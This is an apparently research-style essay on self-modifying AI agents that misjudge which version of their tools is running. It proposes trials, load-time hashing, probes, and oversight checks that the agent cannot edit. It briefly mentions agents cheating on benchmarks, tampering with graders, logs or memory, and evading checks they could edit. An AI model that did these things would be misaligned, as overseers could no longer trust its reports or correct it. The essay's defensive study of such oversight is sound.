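Kim and Kang tested this by running two old and two new copies of GitHub's tool server behind a program that sent each call to one of the four at random. Whenever a call that relied on the new default privacy setting reached an old copy, that copy requested a public repository instead of a private one. Sending related calls to the same copy removed the mismatch.

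In a second test, they ran four copies of the new server on Kubernetes and used an ordinary update to replace them all with the old version while calls were waiting. The service kept the same address throughout. Every waiting call then requested a public repository. Like the pair's test in Codex, these tests show version skew in an agent's tools but don't measure stale beliefs.

F1's method of gradual change should also work for some of an agent's edits. Suppose an agent wants to rename an argument of its search tool from "limit" to "max_results". If it changes the code in one step, any call based on the old description will fail or, worse, run without a limit. The agent could instead make the code accept both names, restart the server, update the description, and remove the old name only when nothing uses it. The order of the first three steps is easy to enforce.

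The last step is harder for an agent. After F1 waits for one lease period, no server can still be using an old schema to save data. An agent has no such guarantee about its own notes and messages, which could contain the name "limit" for as long as the scaffold keeps them.

### An agent's written account of itself

A server's copy of the schema directly controls what the server does. Once an F1 server loads a new schema, it uses that schema for every new write and retains no memory of the old one that could make it revert. An agent, however, can have a tool's new description in its context and still copy its own earlier calls, as most agents with outdated experience did in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

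The agent also describes itself in prose. It may have written "search returns only 20 matches" in a memory file, a plan and a message to the user. Replacing the tool, or even its official description, leaves all three unchanged. No standard protocol finds and corrects such sentences. They usually have no version number that a program could check and no lease that expires, and a scaffold has no simple rule for refusing them. Developers could add version labels and expiry dates, but a label alone did little to help the agents that Xu and colleagues tested.

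The proof for F1 depends on having only a few operations (insert, delete, update and read), so Rae and colleagues could work through what each would do under both schemas. A sentence in an agent's notes can affect almost anything the agent does later, including how it divides up a task or what it tells a user, so nobody can check all the combinations this way.

Errors from a stale self-model may also be harder to notice than upgrade failures. About 70% of the upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues studied had obvious symptoms, such as a crash, but an agent gets no such sign when a search silently stops at 20 matches. The study relied on bug reports, which probably over-represent visible failures, so the true difference may be smaller than the 70% figure suggests.

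An agent that edits its own tools does the work of both the server and the operator. It changes the code, decides whether the change has worked, and then uses the changed code to act. Like Knight's staff, and unlike its servers, the agent has beliefs about which version is running. Knight's staff acted on theirs and removed the wrong version. The precautions that suit such an agent may therefore include ones that Knight lacked, such as a second check of the installation by someone who didn't carry it out.

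## How often agents misjudge the running version, and how to measure it

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured how often agents that edit a tool are wrong about which version is running, so any percentage would be a guess. The error clearly can happen, and it probably did in a few documented cases.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that rewrite their own scaffolds, lists five recurring kinds of failure: instruction files that keep growing, overlapping tools, conflicting edits, cheating on benchmarks, and tampering with graders, logs or memory. The list doesn't include misjudging the running version, but this is only weak evidence that the error is rare, because a survey can only list what researchers have looked for. One system in the survey checks that newly added code runs, to stop unused code from passing by chance, but it doesn't record which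 version the agent believed was running.

Large studies of failed runs don't establish how often agents misjudge the running version either. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents in *Failure as a Process*. Half of the failed runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but it took until about step 16 for half to show any visible sign of it. The agents worked in three fixed scaffolds, so they had little opportunity to misjudge a scaffold they had edited.

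### Why related rates are not a substitute

In a related experiment by Xu and Wu, agents followed outdated instruction files in about nine choices out of ten. In another, by Xu and colleagues, agents with outdated experience used a tool's old form in at least 69% of first writes. But the researchers gave the agents outdated information on purpose, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would have such information after an ordinary edit. The agents also hadn't made the changes themselves, so their behaviour mostly resembled late errors, whereas an agent that has edited a tool itself is more prone to early ones. And an agent can follow an old instruction without believing anything false.

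*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. In it, an agent edits a scaffold and predicts which benchmark tasks each edit will fix or break, and the next round of tests checks the predictions. Of the fixes the agent predicted, 33.7% happened, and it predicted 51.4% of all the fixes that happened. Both figures are about five times what random guessing would give. The agent was worse at predicting which tasks an edit would break. Of the breaks it predicted, 11.8% happened, and it predicted 11.1% of all the breaks that happened, both about twice the random level.

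This measures whether the agent understands what its edits do. Each round starts from the edited scaffold, so there should be no doubt about which version is running. If an edit failed to load, the system would probably judge it ineffective and remove it, leaving the same record as a bad edit.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, tested something similar to a late error. They gave agents 200 tasks based on reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the code needed no changes. The agents proposed unwanted changes in 35% to 65% of cases. However, the code belonged to other projects, and the agents had not made the fixes themselves.

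### MISR and its successor

*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) is an early test of whether agents can inspect and change their own settings and tools. The agent works in a command-line shell on a task with an obstacle that it has to discover. In one task, it must solve a long series of arithmetic problems, but a settings file limits how many messages it can send, so it has to raise the limit first. In another, it must do a large multiplication with a calculator script that gives obviously wrong answers, so it has to repair the script first.

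Harder versions give fewer hints. In the hardest self-modification tasks, a change that breaks rules in a separate file shuts the agent down. No model passed the hardest versions, even when Fronsdal and Lindner counted only the best of ten attempts. The strongest models could nearly always do the arithmetic or puzzles without the obstacle, but succeeded only about half the time when told exactly which setting to change. Fronsdal and Lindner conclude that the models weren't reasoning about their own situation. That is probably part of the explanation, but the failures with explicit instructions suggest that the models also had trouble making the change.

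The models date from 2024 and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. MISR also doesn't test whether an agent knows which version is running. The agent launches the calculator script from the shell, so a repair should take effect at the next call. An agent that always assumed its edits were live would therefore be right.

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) includes eleven challenges that test an agent's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, some of them based on MISR. The agent can edit its own source code and settings, and each model makes 50 attempts at each challenge. In one challenge, the agent needs a database tool that its settings have disabled. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think found and enabled the tool in 70% of attempts, and GPT-4o in 4%. In another challenge, which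 involves a faulty tool, no model succeeded in any attempt. The models tested are well behind current ones.

Phuong and colleagues found that agents succeeded far more often when told about the relevant settings, so the main difficulty was noticing the problem. The program rereads the settings file before every action, so edits take effect immediately. If it read the file only at startup, the same challenges could test for early errors.

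*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) also found that agents were better at repairing problems than at noticing them. Codex wrote programs that produced daily reports from an online service, and the service then changed. When the researchers forced a repair session, Codex fixed all 112 failures in the standard programs, but the programs' own checks rarely triggered a repair. On a scale where a program unaffected by the change scores 1, programs relying on their own checks scored 0.36, compared with 0.33 with no repair and 0.90 with a repair on the day of the change. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can judge if it knows the answer to a question, but this is different from knowing which tool version is running.

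### Randomising a single edit

He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, shows how to study edits one at a time. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually picks one of the parent agent's failed tasks at random and uses it to propose an edit. If the failure shapes the edit, the child should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. He calls the difference *directedness*:

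directedness = result on the chosen task − average result on the parent's other failed tasks,

where a solved task counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0. Both parts come from the same child, so a generally good or bad child doesn't distort the comparison.

Of 145 edits in the public logs, 12 repaired the chosen task, the one whose failure the system had been shown. If the choice had made no difference, the expected number was 16.4. The repair rate was 8.3% for chosen tasks and 11.6% for the others, with a 95% interval for the difference of −8.2 to +2.0 percentage points. So there is no sign that showing the system a particular failure helped it repair that failure. The test had an 89% chance of detecting a boost of 8 points. An edit that helped with every failure equally would show no difference between chosen and other tasks (zero directedness), but it could still be very useful.

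He also shows that a total score can hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. In the main run on SWE-bench, a typical edit repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six.

Another of He's results shows how leaving out failed attempts can mislead. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes sets the goal of keeping the agent within its context limit. Of the children created with this goal, all those that worked and completed enough tests hit the limit less often than their parents. But only 18% of attempts with this goal produced a child that worked and completed enough tests, compared with 40% of other attempts. Across all attempts, the goal raised the share that produced a working child that hit the limit less often by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

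### A trial of the running version

He doesn't measure what an agent believes about its version, but a trial could randomise single edits in a similar way. The search tool that returns only 20 matches would be a good subject:

1. The researchers give an agent the tool's source code and ask it to remove the limit. The tool runs in a tool server.
2. The agent edits the file. The researchers run the edited file in a separate process to make sure that the repair works.
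3. A random draw determines whether the server loads the new code at once or only after a restart. Another determines whether the interface displays "File saved" or "Tool updated successfully".
4. The researchers block calls to the search tool but let the agent read files. They ask how many matches the tool would now return for a word that, as they tell the agent, occurs 31 times. An answer of 20 means that the agent believes the old version is running, and 31 means the new one.
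5. The researchers call the tool themselves, out of the agent's sight, to confirm which version is running.

The success message has the same wording whether or not it is true. False success messages occur in practice. In the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues, a shell reported success for a command that had run no tests. Asking for predictions also has a precedent in *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), where a language model forecasts which tasks an edited agent will pass before anyone tests it.

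The agent needs some way to find the right answer without calling the tool. Otherwise even a perfect agent could only guess. The server could log when it last loaded the search code, and the agent could compare that time with the time of its edit. The log must exist in every trial and look the same apart from the times. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) takes this precaution in its experiment on inherited memories. The stored memory reads the same whether or not it is outdated, and every source record has a status line, so the presence of the line doesn't reveal whether the memory is outdated.

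Step 2 matters because an agent's code often doesn't do what the agent expects. In one test in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), only 7 of 84 tools an agent had written gave any correct answers on new inputs. If the repair were faulty, an agent could be right that its code was live and still predict the wrong output. Making the random draws after this step also avoids the problem in He's example, because neither draw can then affect which edits the researchers leave out.

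The final call is safer to rely on than a version label. *ProbeID* (2026) records a tool whose behaviour changed while its label stayed the same.

With 50 trials of each combination, the design looks like this:

| New code goes live | Message | Trials | Correct answer | Errors if the agent always answers "31" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | "File saved" | 50 | 31 | 0 |
| At once | "Tool updated successfully" | 50 | 31 | 0 |
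| After a restart | "File saved" | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| After a restart | "Tool updated successfully" | 50 | 20 | 50 |

If new code went live at once in half of 200 trials, an agent that always assumes its edits are live would be wrong in 100 of them, no better than tossing a coin. If the code went live at once in 90% of trials, the same agent would be wrong in only 10% and would look well informed.

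### What 50 trials can show

Suppose the agent makes ten errors in the 50 trials where the old code is still running and the interface reports success. The observed rate is 20%, but another 50 trials would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

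(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.2 and n = 50, this gives an interval of about 11% to 33%. With 40 errors in 200 trials, the rate is still 20%, but the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%.

A result of no errors in 50 trials wouldn't show that the true rate is zero. The highest rate consistent with it, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the p for which

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05,

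or about 5.8%. At that rate, an agent that made seven such edits a day, about as many as Hope, could still make an early error every two or three days.

Fifty trials per combination is also rather few for comparing messages. If the error rate were 20% with the neutral message, it would have to be about 45% with the success message for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

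These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they wouldn't be if researchers used the same few tools repeatedly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with old test results, all the cases in which the smaller model broke correct code came from 4 of the 27 tasks. If 50 trials used ten tools five times each, and results for the same tool had a correlation of 0.3, the 50 trials would provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. To handle a similar problem, He resampled whole groups of edits with the same parent.

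Using a different tool in each trial would be better. *MCPEvol-Bench* has version histories of real MCP servers, so it would be a good source of realistic edits, such as replacing a tool's implementation or making an optional argument required. Edits that change only a tool's description wouldn't work for this trial, because the old and new versions would return the same output.

### Why one error rate is not enough

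An agent that always answers "31" makes an early error in every trial where the old code is still running and never makes a late error. An agent that always answers "20" does the opposite. Both have an overall error rate of 50%, but the first needs to learn that edits can be delayed, and the second needs to learn that they can take effect. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce a bug before changing any code, the agents made fewer needless changes but left some partly fixed bugs alone.

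With separate rates, researchers could also estimate how often the error would occur in a particular product. If s is the share of decisions after an edit that the agent makes while the old version is still running, then

misjudgement rate = s × early error rate + (1 − s) × late error rate.

Suppose the early error rate is 20% and the late error rate is 4%. If the agent mostly edits tool servers and s is 90%, its misjudgement rate is 18.4%. If it mostly edits scripts that take effect at the next call and s is 5%, the rate is 4.8%. This estimate is rough because the two error rates might also differ between products, but it shows why there may be no single misjudgement rate for all agents.

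The trial would catch only one kind of late error, in which the agent doesn't realise that its edit took effect immediately. The agent in the earlier example made a different kind of late error. It knew that the old code was running but then missed the restart. To measure this second kind, researchers could let the agent confirm that the old code is running, restart the server without telling it in half of those trials, and ask for another prediction.

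Researchers should also measure error rates separately before and after a check. An early error may do no harm if the agent always tests a tool before relying on it. An error that remains after the check is more serious, because the agent has seen the evidence and misread it. Researchers should use inputs that make the old version return a plausible wrong answer, such as 20 matches, and not just an error message. Agents flag plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors, according to earlier work cited in *Accepted but Wrong* (2026).

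To measure errors after a check, researchers would have to ask the agent which version produced the result, or observe whether it restarts the server or edits the file again. A second prediction isn't enough. Suppose the agent searches and gets 20 matches. It will correctly predict that the next search will also stop at 20 whether it thinks the old code is still running or the new code is live but faulty, and the second belief is still an early error.

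Asking for a prediction may also make the agent more careful than usual, so some trials should let it work on a task without being asked for one, to see whether it checks the tool unprompted. Researchers could also calculate the misjudgement rate per decision by recording the step at which each wrong belief begins and ends, much as Zhao and colleagues did for errors in general.

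## Checks that detect or prevent the error

After editing one of its tools, an agent can check five things: that the file changed, that the process restarted, that the process loaded the intended code, that the tool behaves as intended, and that its own context and notes describe the new version. In the KiCad exchange, the developer agent had good evidence only that the file had changed. Most of these checks are easy to run, but it is harder to know what a passed check has not established.

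### Did the file change?

The agent reads the file back from its full path, or uses Git to show what changed since the last commit. This takes one command and catches an edit that never happened, for example because a sed command found nothing to replace. The agent needs little else for a script that starts afresh on every call, but the check proves much less for a tool server, which may still be running code it loaded before the edit.

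### Did the process restart?

An operating system gives every process a number, called the process identifier, and records when the process started. An agent can check whether a restart produced a new process by comparing both values from before and after. The start time matters because the system eventually reuses identifiers. mcpmon, a program that restarts a tool server when its files change, logs the new identifier each time. If the KiCad server had returned its identifier with every result, the agents would have known by message 007 whether reconnecting had started a new process.

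A restarted process can still use old code or settings. Gemini CLI restarted servers with their old launch settings, and Claude Code restarted with an old copy of a plugin. In a later reply in *MCP server regression*, a user of Cursor 3.12.30 reported that even fully restarting Cursor no longer made it pick up a project's tool servers.

To tell whether a tool server has restarted, the agent also has to check the right process. *MCPFlow* (Hilaiel, 2026) describes a proxy that passes messages between Claude Code and a tool server and can restart the server on request. Claude Code launches only the proxy, whose process identifier stays the same however often the server restarts. An agent that checked the proxy's identifier would wrongly conclude that the server had not restarted.

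### Which code did the process load?

A server can answer this by hashing its source files as it loads them. In this Python example, the search tool consists of two files:

```python
import hashlib, os
from pathlib import Path

FILES = ("settings.py", "search.py")
loaded, tool = {}, {}

for name in FILES:                              # once, at startup
    source = Path(name).read_bytes()
    loaded[name] = hashlib.sha256(source).hexdigest()
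    exec(compile(source, name, "exec"), tool)   # run the bytes just hashed

def answer(query):                              # on every call
    return {"matches": tool["search"](query),
            "loaded": loaded,
            "process": os.getpid()}
```

The scaffold, which has the same list of files, compares the hashes in each result with the files on disk:

```python
def is_current(result):
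    stored = {name: hashlib.sha256(Path(name).read_bytes()).hexdigest()
              for name in FILES}
    return result["loaded"] == stored
```

The server reads each file once and runs the same bytes it hashed. If it imported the file and then hashed it, an edit in between would pair the old code with the new code's hash.

Suppose a developer moves the hashing into `answer`, so that the server reads the files again on every call. This looks like an improvement, since the hash is now always fresh. But the server would then be hashing the stored version. With the hashes shortened to two characters, the example of the edit at step 10 and the restart at step 30 looks like this:

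| Steps | Running code | Hash taken at load | Hash taken at call | Hash of stored file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Old | a1 | a1 | a1 |
| 11–29 | Old | a1 | 7c | 7c |
| 30–50 | New | 7c | 7c | 7c |

From step 11 to step 29, the hash taken at load differs from the stored hash, which reveals the old code. The hash taken at call matches throughout because the scaffold is comparing the file with itself. An agent that relied on the call-time hash would make an early error and have a successful check to support it.

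In that example, the agent's first search after the edit came at step 12, and with the correct version its result would have carried the old hash. If the agent also searched at step 30 and acted on every hash it received, it would have been wrong only at steps 11, 12 and 30, for a misjudgement rate of 3/40, or 7.5%, instead of 35%. The check adds a few milliseconds per call, and the scaffold needs to interrupt the agent only when the comparison fails.

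The metadata of MCP results is a suitable place for this information. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), servers should include their name and version in every result's metadata, and they can add their own fields under a vendor's prefix. The name and version are self-reported, and the specification advises against basing security decisions on them. A version number also helps only if someone raises it after every edit, whereas a hash changes automatically. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal that would require servers to publish a hash for every tool. The proposal was still open in May 2026, and Model Context Protocol does not list it among the changes made that July.

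Other designs check the code in memory or only its name. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a registry that issues each tool a certificate and recomputes the certificate's hashes on every call. One hash covers the function's compiled instructions in memory, so recomputing it checks the instructions that will run. But Python stores large numbers and text separately from those instructions, so raising a limit from 2,000 to 5,000 would leave that hash unchanged. A second hash, of the source, should catch such a change, but if the registry obtained the source with Python's standard inspection function, it would be reading the file on disk, which may differ from the code in memory. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) identifies each approved tool by its module and function name, which would catch a swapped tool but not an edit within the function. Its simulation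 also runs the check only once, when a request first arrives.

### Dependencies, caches and several copies of a server

The two hashes in the example cover only two files. If `search.py` uses an outside library and an update to that library removes the limit, neither hash changes. The hashes also don't cover the server's own file, which contains `answer`. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a much fuller record, with a hash for every loaded file, the package versions, the installation path, the language runtime version and one combined hash for the whole set. It also gives a good reason to prefer hashes to version labels. At one release of Codex, a dependency list labelled 150 of the project's own packages as version 0.0.0, while the release declared version 0.154.0, so a check that compared those labels would have raised a false alarm.

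A result can be old even when it comes with a complete record of the current code. If the server saves search results, it may return 20 matches that the old code found and attach the new code's hash to them. Storing each result under the hash of the code that produced it prevents this.

A single tool reply can also mix old and new information. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (Shi, 2026) studied tools that answer questions about a code repository using both the current files and an index of which functions call which. In one test, a script renamed a function and updated the code that called it. The tool's reply contained the new calling code but a link to the old function name, a combination that had never existed in the repository. Scripts made all the edits, so the test is evidence about the tools and not about what an agent would believe.

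Shi found one mixed reply and one invalid reply in 150 trials, both within a millisecond of the edit. After Shi required every reply to come from one complete revision, another 150 trials produced neither. That difference is small, but a second test showed a much clearer one. Two released tools, CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp, each gave mixed replies in all 30 of their trials, while Shi's corrected tool gave none. However, codebase-memory-mcp needed a manual command to refresh its index, so a mixed reply before that command was to be expected. A server can prevent mixed replies by waiting, reporting that it is unavailable, or answering entirely from one revision. Hashing each component separately wouldn't be enough, because every component in a mixed reply can have a valid hash.

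When a server runs as several copies, a check made at connection no longer covers later calls, because the MCP revision that Model Context Protocol (2026) announced lets any request go to any copy. If one of eight copies is old, as at Knight Capital, and each call goes to a copy at random, it takes 23 calls to have a 95% chance of reaching the old one. A hash in every result identifies the old copy as soon as it answers, but by then the call has had its effect. For calls that change data, the scaffold could send the hash it expects, and the server could refuse the call if what it has loaded doesn't match. That would have stopped the waiting calls in Kim and Kang's experiment from requesting public repositories.

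### Which instructions did the agent read?

Instruction files need their own check because the copy that matters is the one in the model's context. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentX-Model, a pair of agents that run experiments on recommendation systems. When AgentX-Model's plans repeatedly omit something, a repair agent proposes a change to the instructions for writing plans. The system then generates new plans under both the current and the proposed instructions and compares the results.

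That comparison would be useless if both runs read the same file. AgentX therefore loads each version in an isolated environment outside the working repository and uses a marker to check which version the run read. The marker could be a phrase unique to each version that must also appear in the record of the run. Isolation makes the check more reliable, because an agent working in the repository might find the other version there and end up with both markers in its context.

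The method requires an extra environment and a fresh set of plans for each version. It can show that the instructions reached the model, but not that the model followed them. If somebody revises the instructions and forgets to change the marker, an old copy will still pass the check. A scaffold could avoid this by hashing the instruction text when sending it to the model.

In an evaluation of an earlier revision, the share of first drafts with all the required parts rose from 37.5% to 95% on 40 inputs. A change that large is good evidence that the new instructions were in effect, even without a marker. A marker is most useful when the scores hardly change, because the revision may then have been useless or may never have loaded. Yang and colleagues report no case in which an agent was wrong about its instructions, though an agent here did propose the edit to its own instructions, and a person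 approved it.

### Does the tool behave as intended?

A probe tests behaviour directly, so it can catch faults in dependencies and caches that a hash would miss. To probe the search tool, the agent can search for a word that it knows occurs 31 times and check that the tool returns 31 matches.

The probe has to fail on the old version. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which agents write programs for grading other agents' work, applies a similar rule. If a grading program accepts an answer known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting files, the system has the program rewritten. An agent can do the same check by running its probe before the edit. A search for a word with five matches would pass then, so the agent would know to choose a different word.

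A check has to use the same route as the real work. The instructions for checking work in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) are to run the actual command or interface and observe the result. A test in a new process, like the 293 tests in the KiCad project, doesn't meet this condition.

The check also has to test the result that matters. The same instructions warn against a weaker check that a wrong answer could pass. The count of 22 power symbols was such a check, as was the success status that Mehtiyev and colleagues observed for commands that had run no tests.

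A probe requires at least one call, and more if the agent must first prepare suitable data. Some tools, such as one that sends payments, are unsafe to probe unless they have a test mode. A probe also checks only the behaviour it exercises, and only on the copy of the server that answers.

A failed probe alone left the KiCad agents unsure whether the new code was faulty or had never loaded. Combining the probe with a load-time hash mostly removes the ambiguity:

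| Loaded hash matches the stored file? | Probe result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | New behaviour | The edit is live and works on this input |
| Yes | Old behaviour | The new code is faulty, or a dependency or cache is old |
| No | Old behaviour | The old code is still running and needs a restart |
| No | New behaviour | The probe doesn't separate the versions, or somebody has edited the file again |

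### Are the context and notes correct?

Once the tool works, the scaffold should fetch the tool's description again, replace the old one in the model's context, and find saved notes that depend on the old behaviour. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* describes Concord, which can replace old file contents in the context. The sentence Xu and Wu tested can stop an outdated instruction file from overriding the code. Neither would find a note reading "search in small folders" that an agent wrote because of the old limit.

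MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes a server that detects when a client has old tool definitions and adds a message for the model to the tool's response. If only the guidance has changed, the model adopts the new guidance without telling the user. If there are new tools or arguments, the model mentions at a convenient moment that the user could reconnect. If old calls would break, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect. This method needs no change to the client, which is an advantage because many clients have ignored change notices.

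MCProspero gives no figures on how often models act on these messages, and a bare notice of an update had little effect in experiments by Xu and colleagues. The method also depends on models following text in a tool's response, which developers train them to treat with caution. Because its hashes cover the tool's interface, the method would probably not detect a repair like the KiCad pin fix, which changed only the code behind the interface.

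### A self-model drawn from records

The checks described so far correct one belief at a time. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes SARSI, a more general arrangement in which the agent's description of itself comes from outside records. "Self-aware" here refers only to testable functions, not to experience. The agent's identity and permissions come from signed files, its available tools from a registry, its abilities from test results, and its history from logs designed to reveal tampering. The language model may interpret and summarise these records, but separate services write the authoritative entries.

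Before a task, an ordinary program selects the relevant entries from the agent's self-model and gives them to the model with a pointer to the evidence for each. Each entry also has a status, such as observed, inferred or assumed. After editing its search tool, an agent could record "the search tool has no limit" as an assumption and change that status only after probing the tool. After a restart, a continuity test checks whether the agent can tell which parts of itself it has kept, which are new and which abilities it no longer has. When a tool changes, estimates of the agent's ability count for less until new tests confirm them.

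Yang proposes measuring the result as

self-report fidelity = verified claims about itself / testable claims about itself,

with tests that include secretly swapped tools and outdated records of ability. This is close to what a study of stale self-models needs, but one total could hide the error. An agent that makes 50 testable claims and is wrong only about the version of its search tool scores 98%.

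SARSI predicts that agents with such records will judge their abilities better than agents relying on their context, but it has not been implemented, so this is untested. A registry filled from the code repository would have listed the KiCad fix as present while the old code was running. To catch this error, the registry has to store what each process has loaded, much as `observedGeneration` in Kubernetes records what a controller has processed.

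Signing a record doesn't ensure that it's accurate, because a server that hashes the wrong file can sign the wrong hash. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that a valid signature establishes who produced a record, but not that its claims are true or that it includes every relevant fact.

### Restart or hot reload?

The usual objection to restarting a tool server is that it interrupts the agent and may cost it the conversation. MCPFlow removes most of that objection. Its proxy adds one tool, `recompile`, which works as follows:

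1. The proxy stops the old server.
2. It builds the new program from source.
3. If the build succeeds, it starts the new server.
4. It repeats the opening handshake that the client sent at the start, as older versions of MCP require.
5. It returns a message that the rebuild succeeded.

Hilaiel describes a session in which a screenshot tool crashed when Claude called it. Claude edited the tool's code, called `recompile` and took a working screenshot about thirty seconds later. This screenshot was a good test of whether the edit had taken effect, because the old version had failed on the same request. We don't know what Claude believed about the tool between the two attempts.

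Because of the order of the steps, no server is running if the build fails, so the next call returns an error and the agent can't mistake old code for new. However, the proxy sends the success message as soon as it has launched the new server, before that server has answered any requests. The published code also doesn't notify the client that the tool list may have changed, so the client could keep an old description of a tool whose code is new, as in Cursor. The restart erases whatever the server held in memory, so an agent that had loaded a simulation before calling `recompile` would have to load it again, and might not realise this.

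Hot reload avoids that loss, but it can leave old and new code running together, and the reloading mechanism may itself be out of date. mcp-tool-factory's *Restart Instructions* cover a server that was still running code from before a fix to its hot reload. The user had to quit and reopen Claude Desktop, then call an example tool and check its output for a particular message.

A restart seems the better default for tools an agent edits itself. Hot reload makes more sense where the system tracks old references, as Cordis does for plugins that follow its rules, or where a restart would destroy hours of work. It is also better for the agent to request the restart than for a program to trigger it. mcpmon restarts the server whenever a watched file changes, so an agent that edits `settings.py` and then `search.py` could briefly have a server running with only the first edit. A restart the agent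 requests comes after the whole edit and leaves a record in its context. If something else triggers the restart, the scaffold should tell the agent, as MOSS does after a swap.

### Who should hold the comparison?

An agent that can edit its tools may also be able to edit the check, and could break it by accident. Suppose the server and the scaffold import the same hashing function, and the agent, while tidying the code, introduces a bug that makes it return an empty string. The two hashes will then always match, so the check can no longer detect a difference.

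*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can propose new rules for its own behaviour but can't edit the evaluator, the test cases, the program that accepts or rejects rules, or the record of accepted rules. In experiments, the program rejected 383 proposals after replaying earlier cases. Of these, 211 had helped with the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. An agent that judged each rule only by the problem it was meant to fix would have kept all 211. The study tested changes to instructions and didn't test the agent's beliefs about its running version, but the result is a strong argument for evaluating changes outside the agent's control. The design assumes that the agent isn't trying to get around it.

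A checking program that is designed to be separate can be poorly isolated in practice. In *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), the checking program recomputes the hashes itself instead of relying on the ones it receives, and in tests it rejected forged, outdated and altered receipts. But the checks and the publication of results run on the same machine under the same user account, and no test had an agent try to reach the checking program. The receipts also don't record which version of the checking program issued them, so an old approval could still look valid after the rules had changed.

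In the Python example, the scaffold makes the comparison but still relies on the server to report its own hash, and the agent can edit the server. A separate launcher can provide a stronger check by copying the source into a read-only folder, hashing the copy and starting the server from it. The launcher's hash then identifies the files the server was started from, without relying on the server's report. Yang would also run the controlling services under a different administrative identity, and on a separate machine if the risk is high. For honest mistakes, a small launcher that the agent can't write to is probably enough, although some repairs will be slower because a person has to fix the launcher when it breaks.

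### When a safety assessment describes an old scaffold

People who assess an agent's safety can make a similar error. They test the agent with one scaffold, and everyone keeps relying on the results after the agent rewrites that scaffold.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that under current safety policies, a scaffold could rewrite itself between assessments without necessarily prompting a new one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test their models with good scaffolds, but they mostly reassess the models after changes in training. Google DeepMind, for example, does so at the end of a training run, and Anthropic after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's policy comes closer to covering self-editing scaffolds because it includes agent systems that substantially extend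 what AI can do, but OpenAI judges when that has happened.

How much this matters depends on how far a scaffold can change what a fixed model can do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, an experiment that keeps the model fixed and adds abilities one at a time, starting with no tools, then adding running tests, searching code, and finally writing and keeping tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with a fixed model already suggest that the effect can be large.

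Evaluators could store a hash of the scaffold with each assessment, covering tools, instructions and dependencies, and treat the assessment as out of date when the running scaffold no longer matches. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, already supports part of this by defining an agent's scaffold in versioned files. However, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that Inspect doesn't record whether the agent extended its abilities during a test, for instance by writing a script that it used again later. Evaluators would therefore need to hash the scaffold at both the start and end of each run.

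Requiring a full assessment after every edit would be impractical for an agent like Hope, which changes its own code several times a day. Evaluators could require one only for new tools or permissions and run a short set of tests after smaller edits. But someone would have to decide which edits are small, and as MCProspero observes, rewording a tool's description can change how a model uses it. Memory is even harder to handle, because including it in the hash makes the assessment lapse after almost every session, while leaving it out means the agent's behaviour can change without changing the hash.

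### Which checks catch which error

| Check | Early error | Late error | A case it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the edited file | Only if the edit itself failed | No | An old process still running |
| Compare process identifier and start time | Yes, if nothing restarted | Reveals a restart the agent didn't know about | A restart from an old copy |
| Load-time hash in every result | Yes | Yes, at the next call | An old library or saved result |
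| Expected hash sent with each call | Blocks the call before it has an effect | Only if the scaffold sends the hash of the version the agent last saw | Anything the hash doesn't cover |
| Probe | Yes, if it fails on the old version | Yes, if the agent repeats it | Behaviour it doesn't exercise; other copies of the server |
| Marker in the instructions | Yes | Yes | Instructions that the model read but didn't follow |
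| Refreshed tool list and corrected notes | Only if they reflect the running version | Yes, for the text that changes | Old calls that the agent copies from its context |
| Self-model drawn from outside records | Yes, if the records cover running code | Yes, under the same condition | A registry that lists only stored versions |
| Assessment tied to a scaffold hash | No | Yes, for the evaluators | Changes in memory, if the hash leaves it out |
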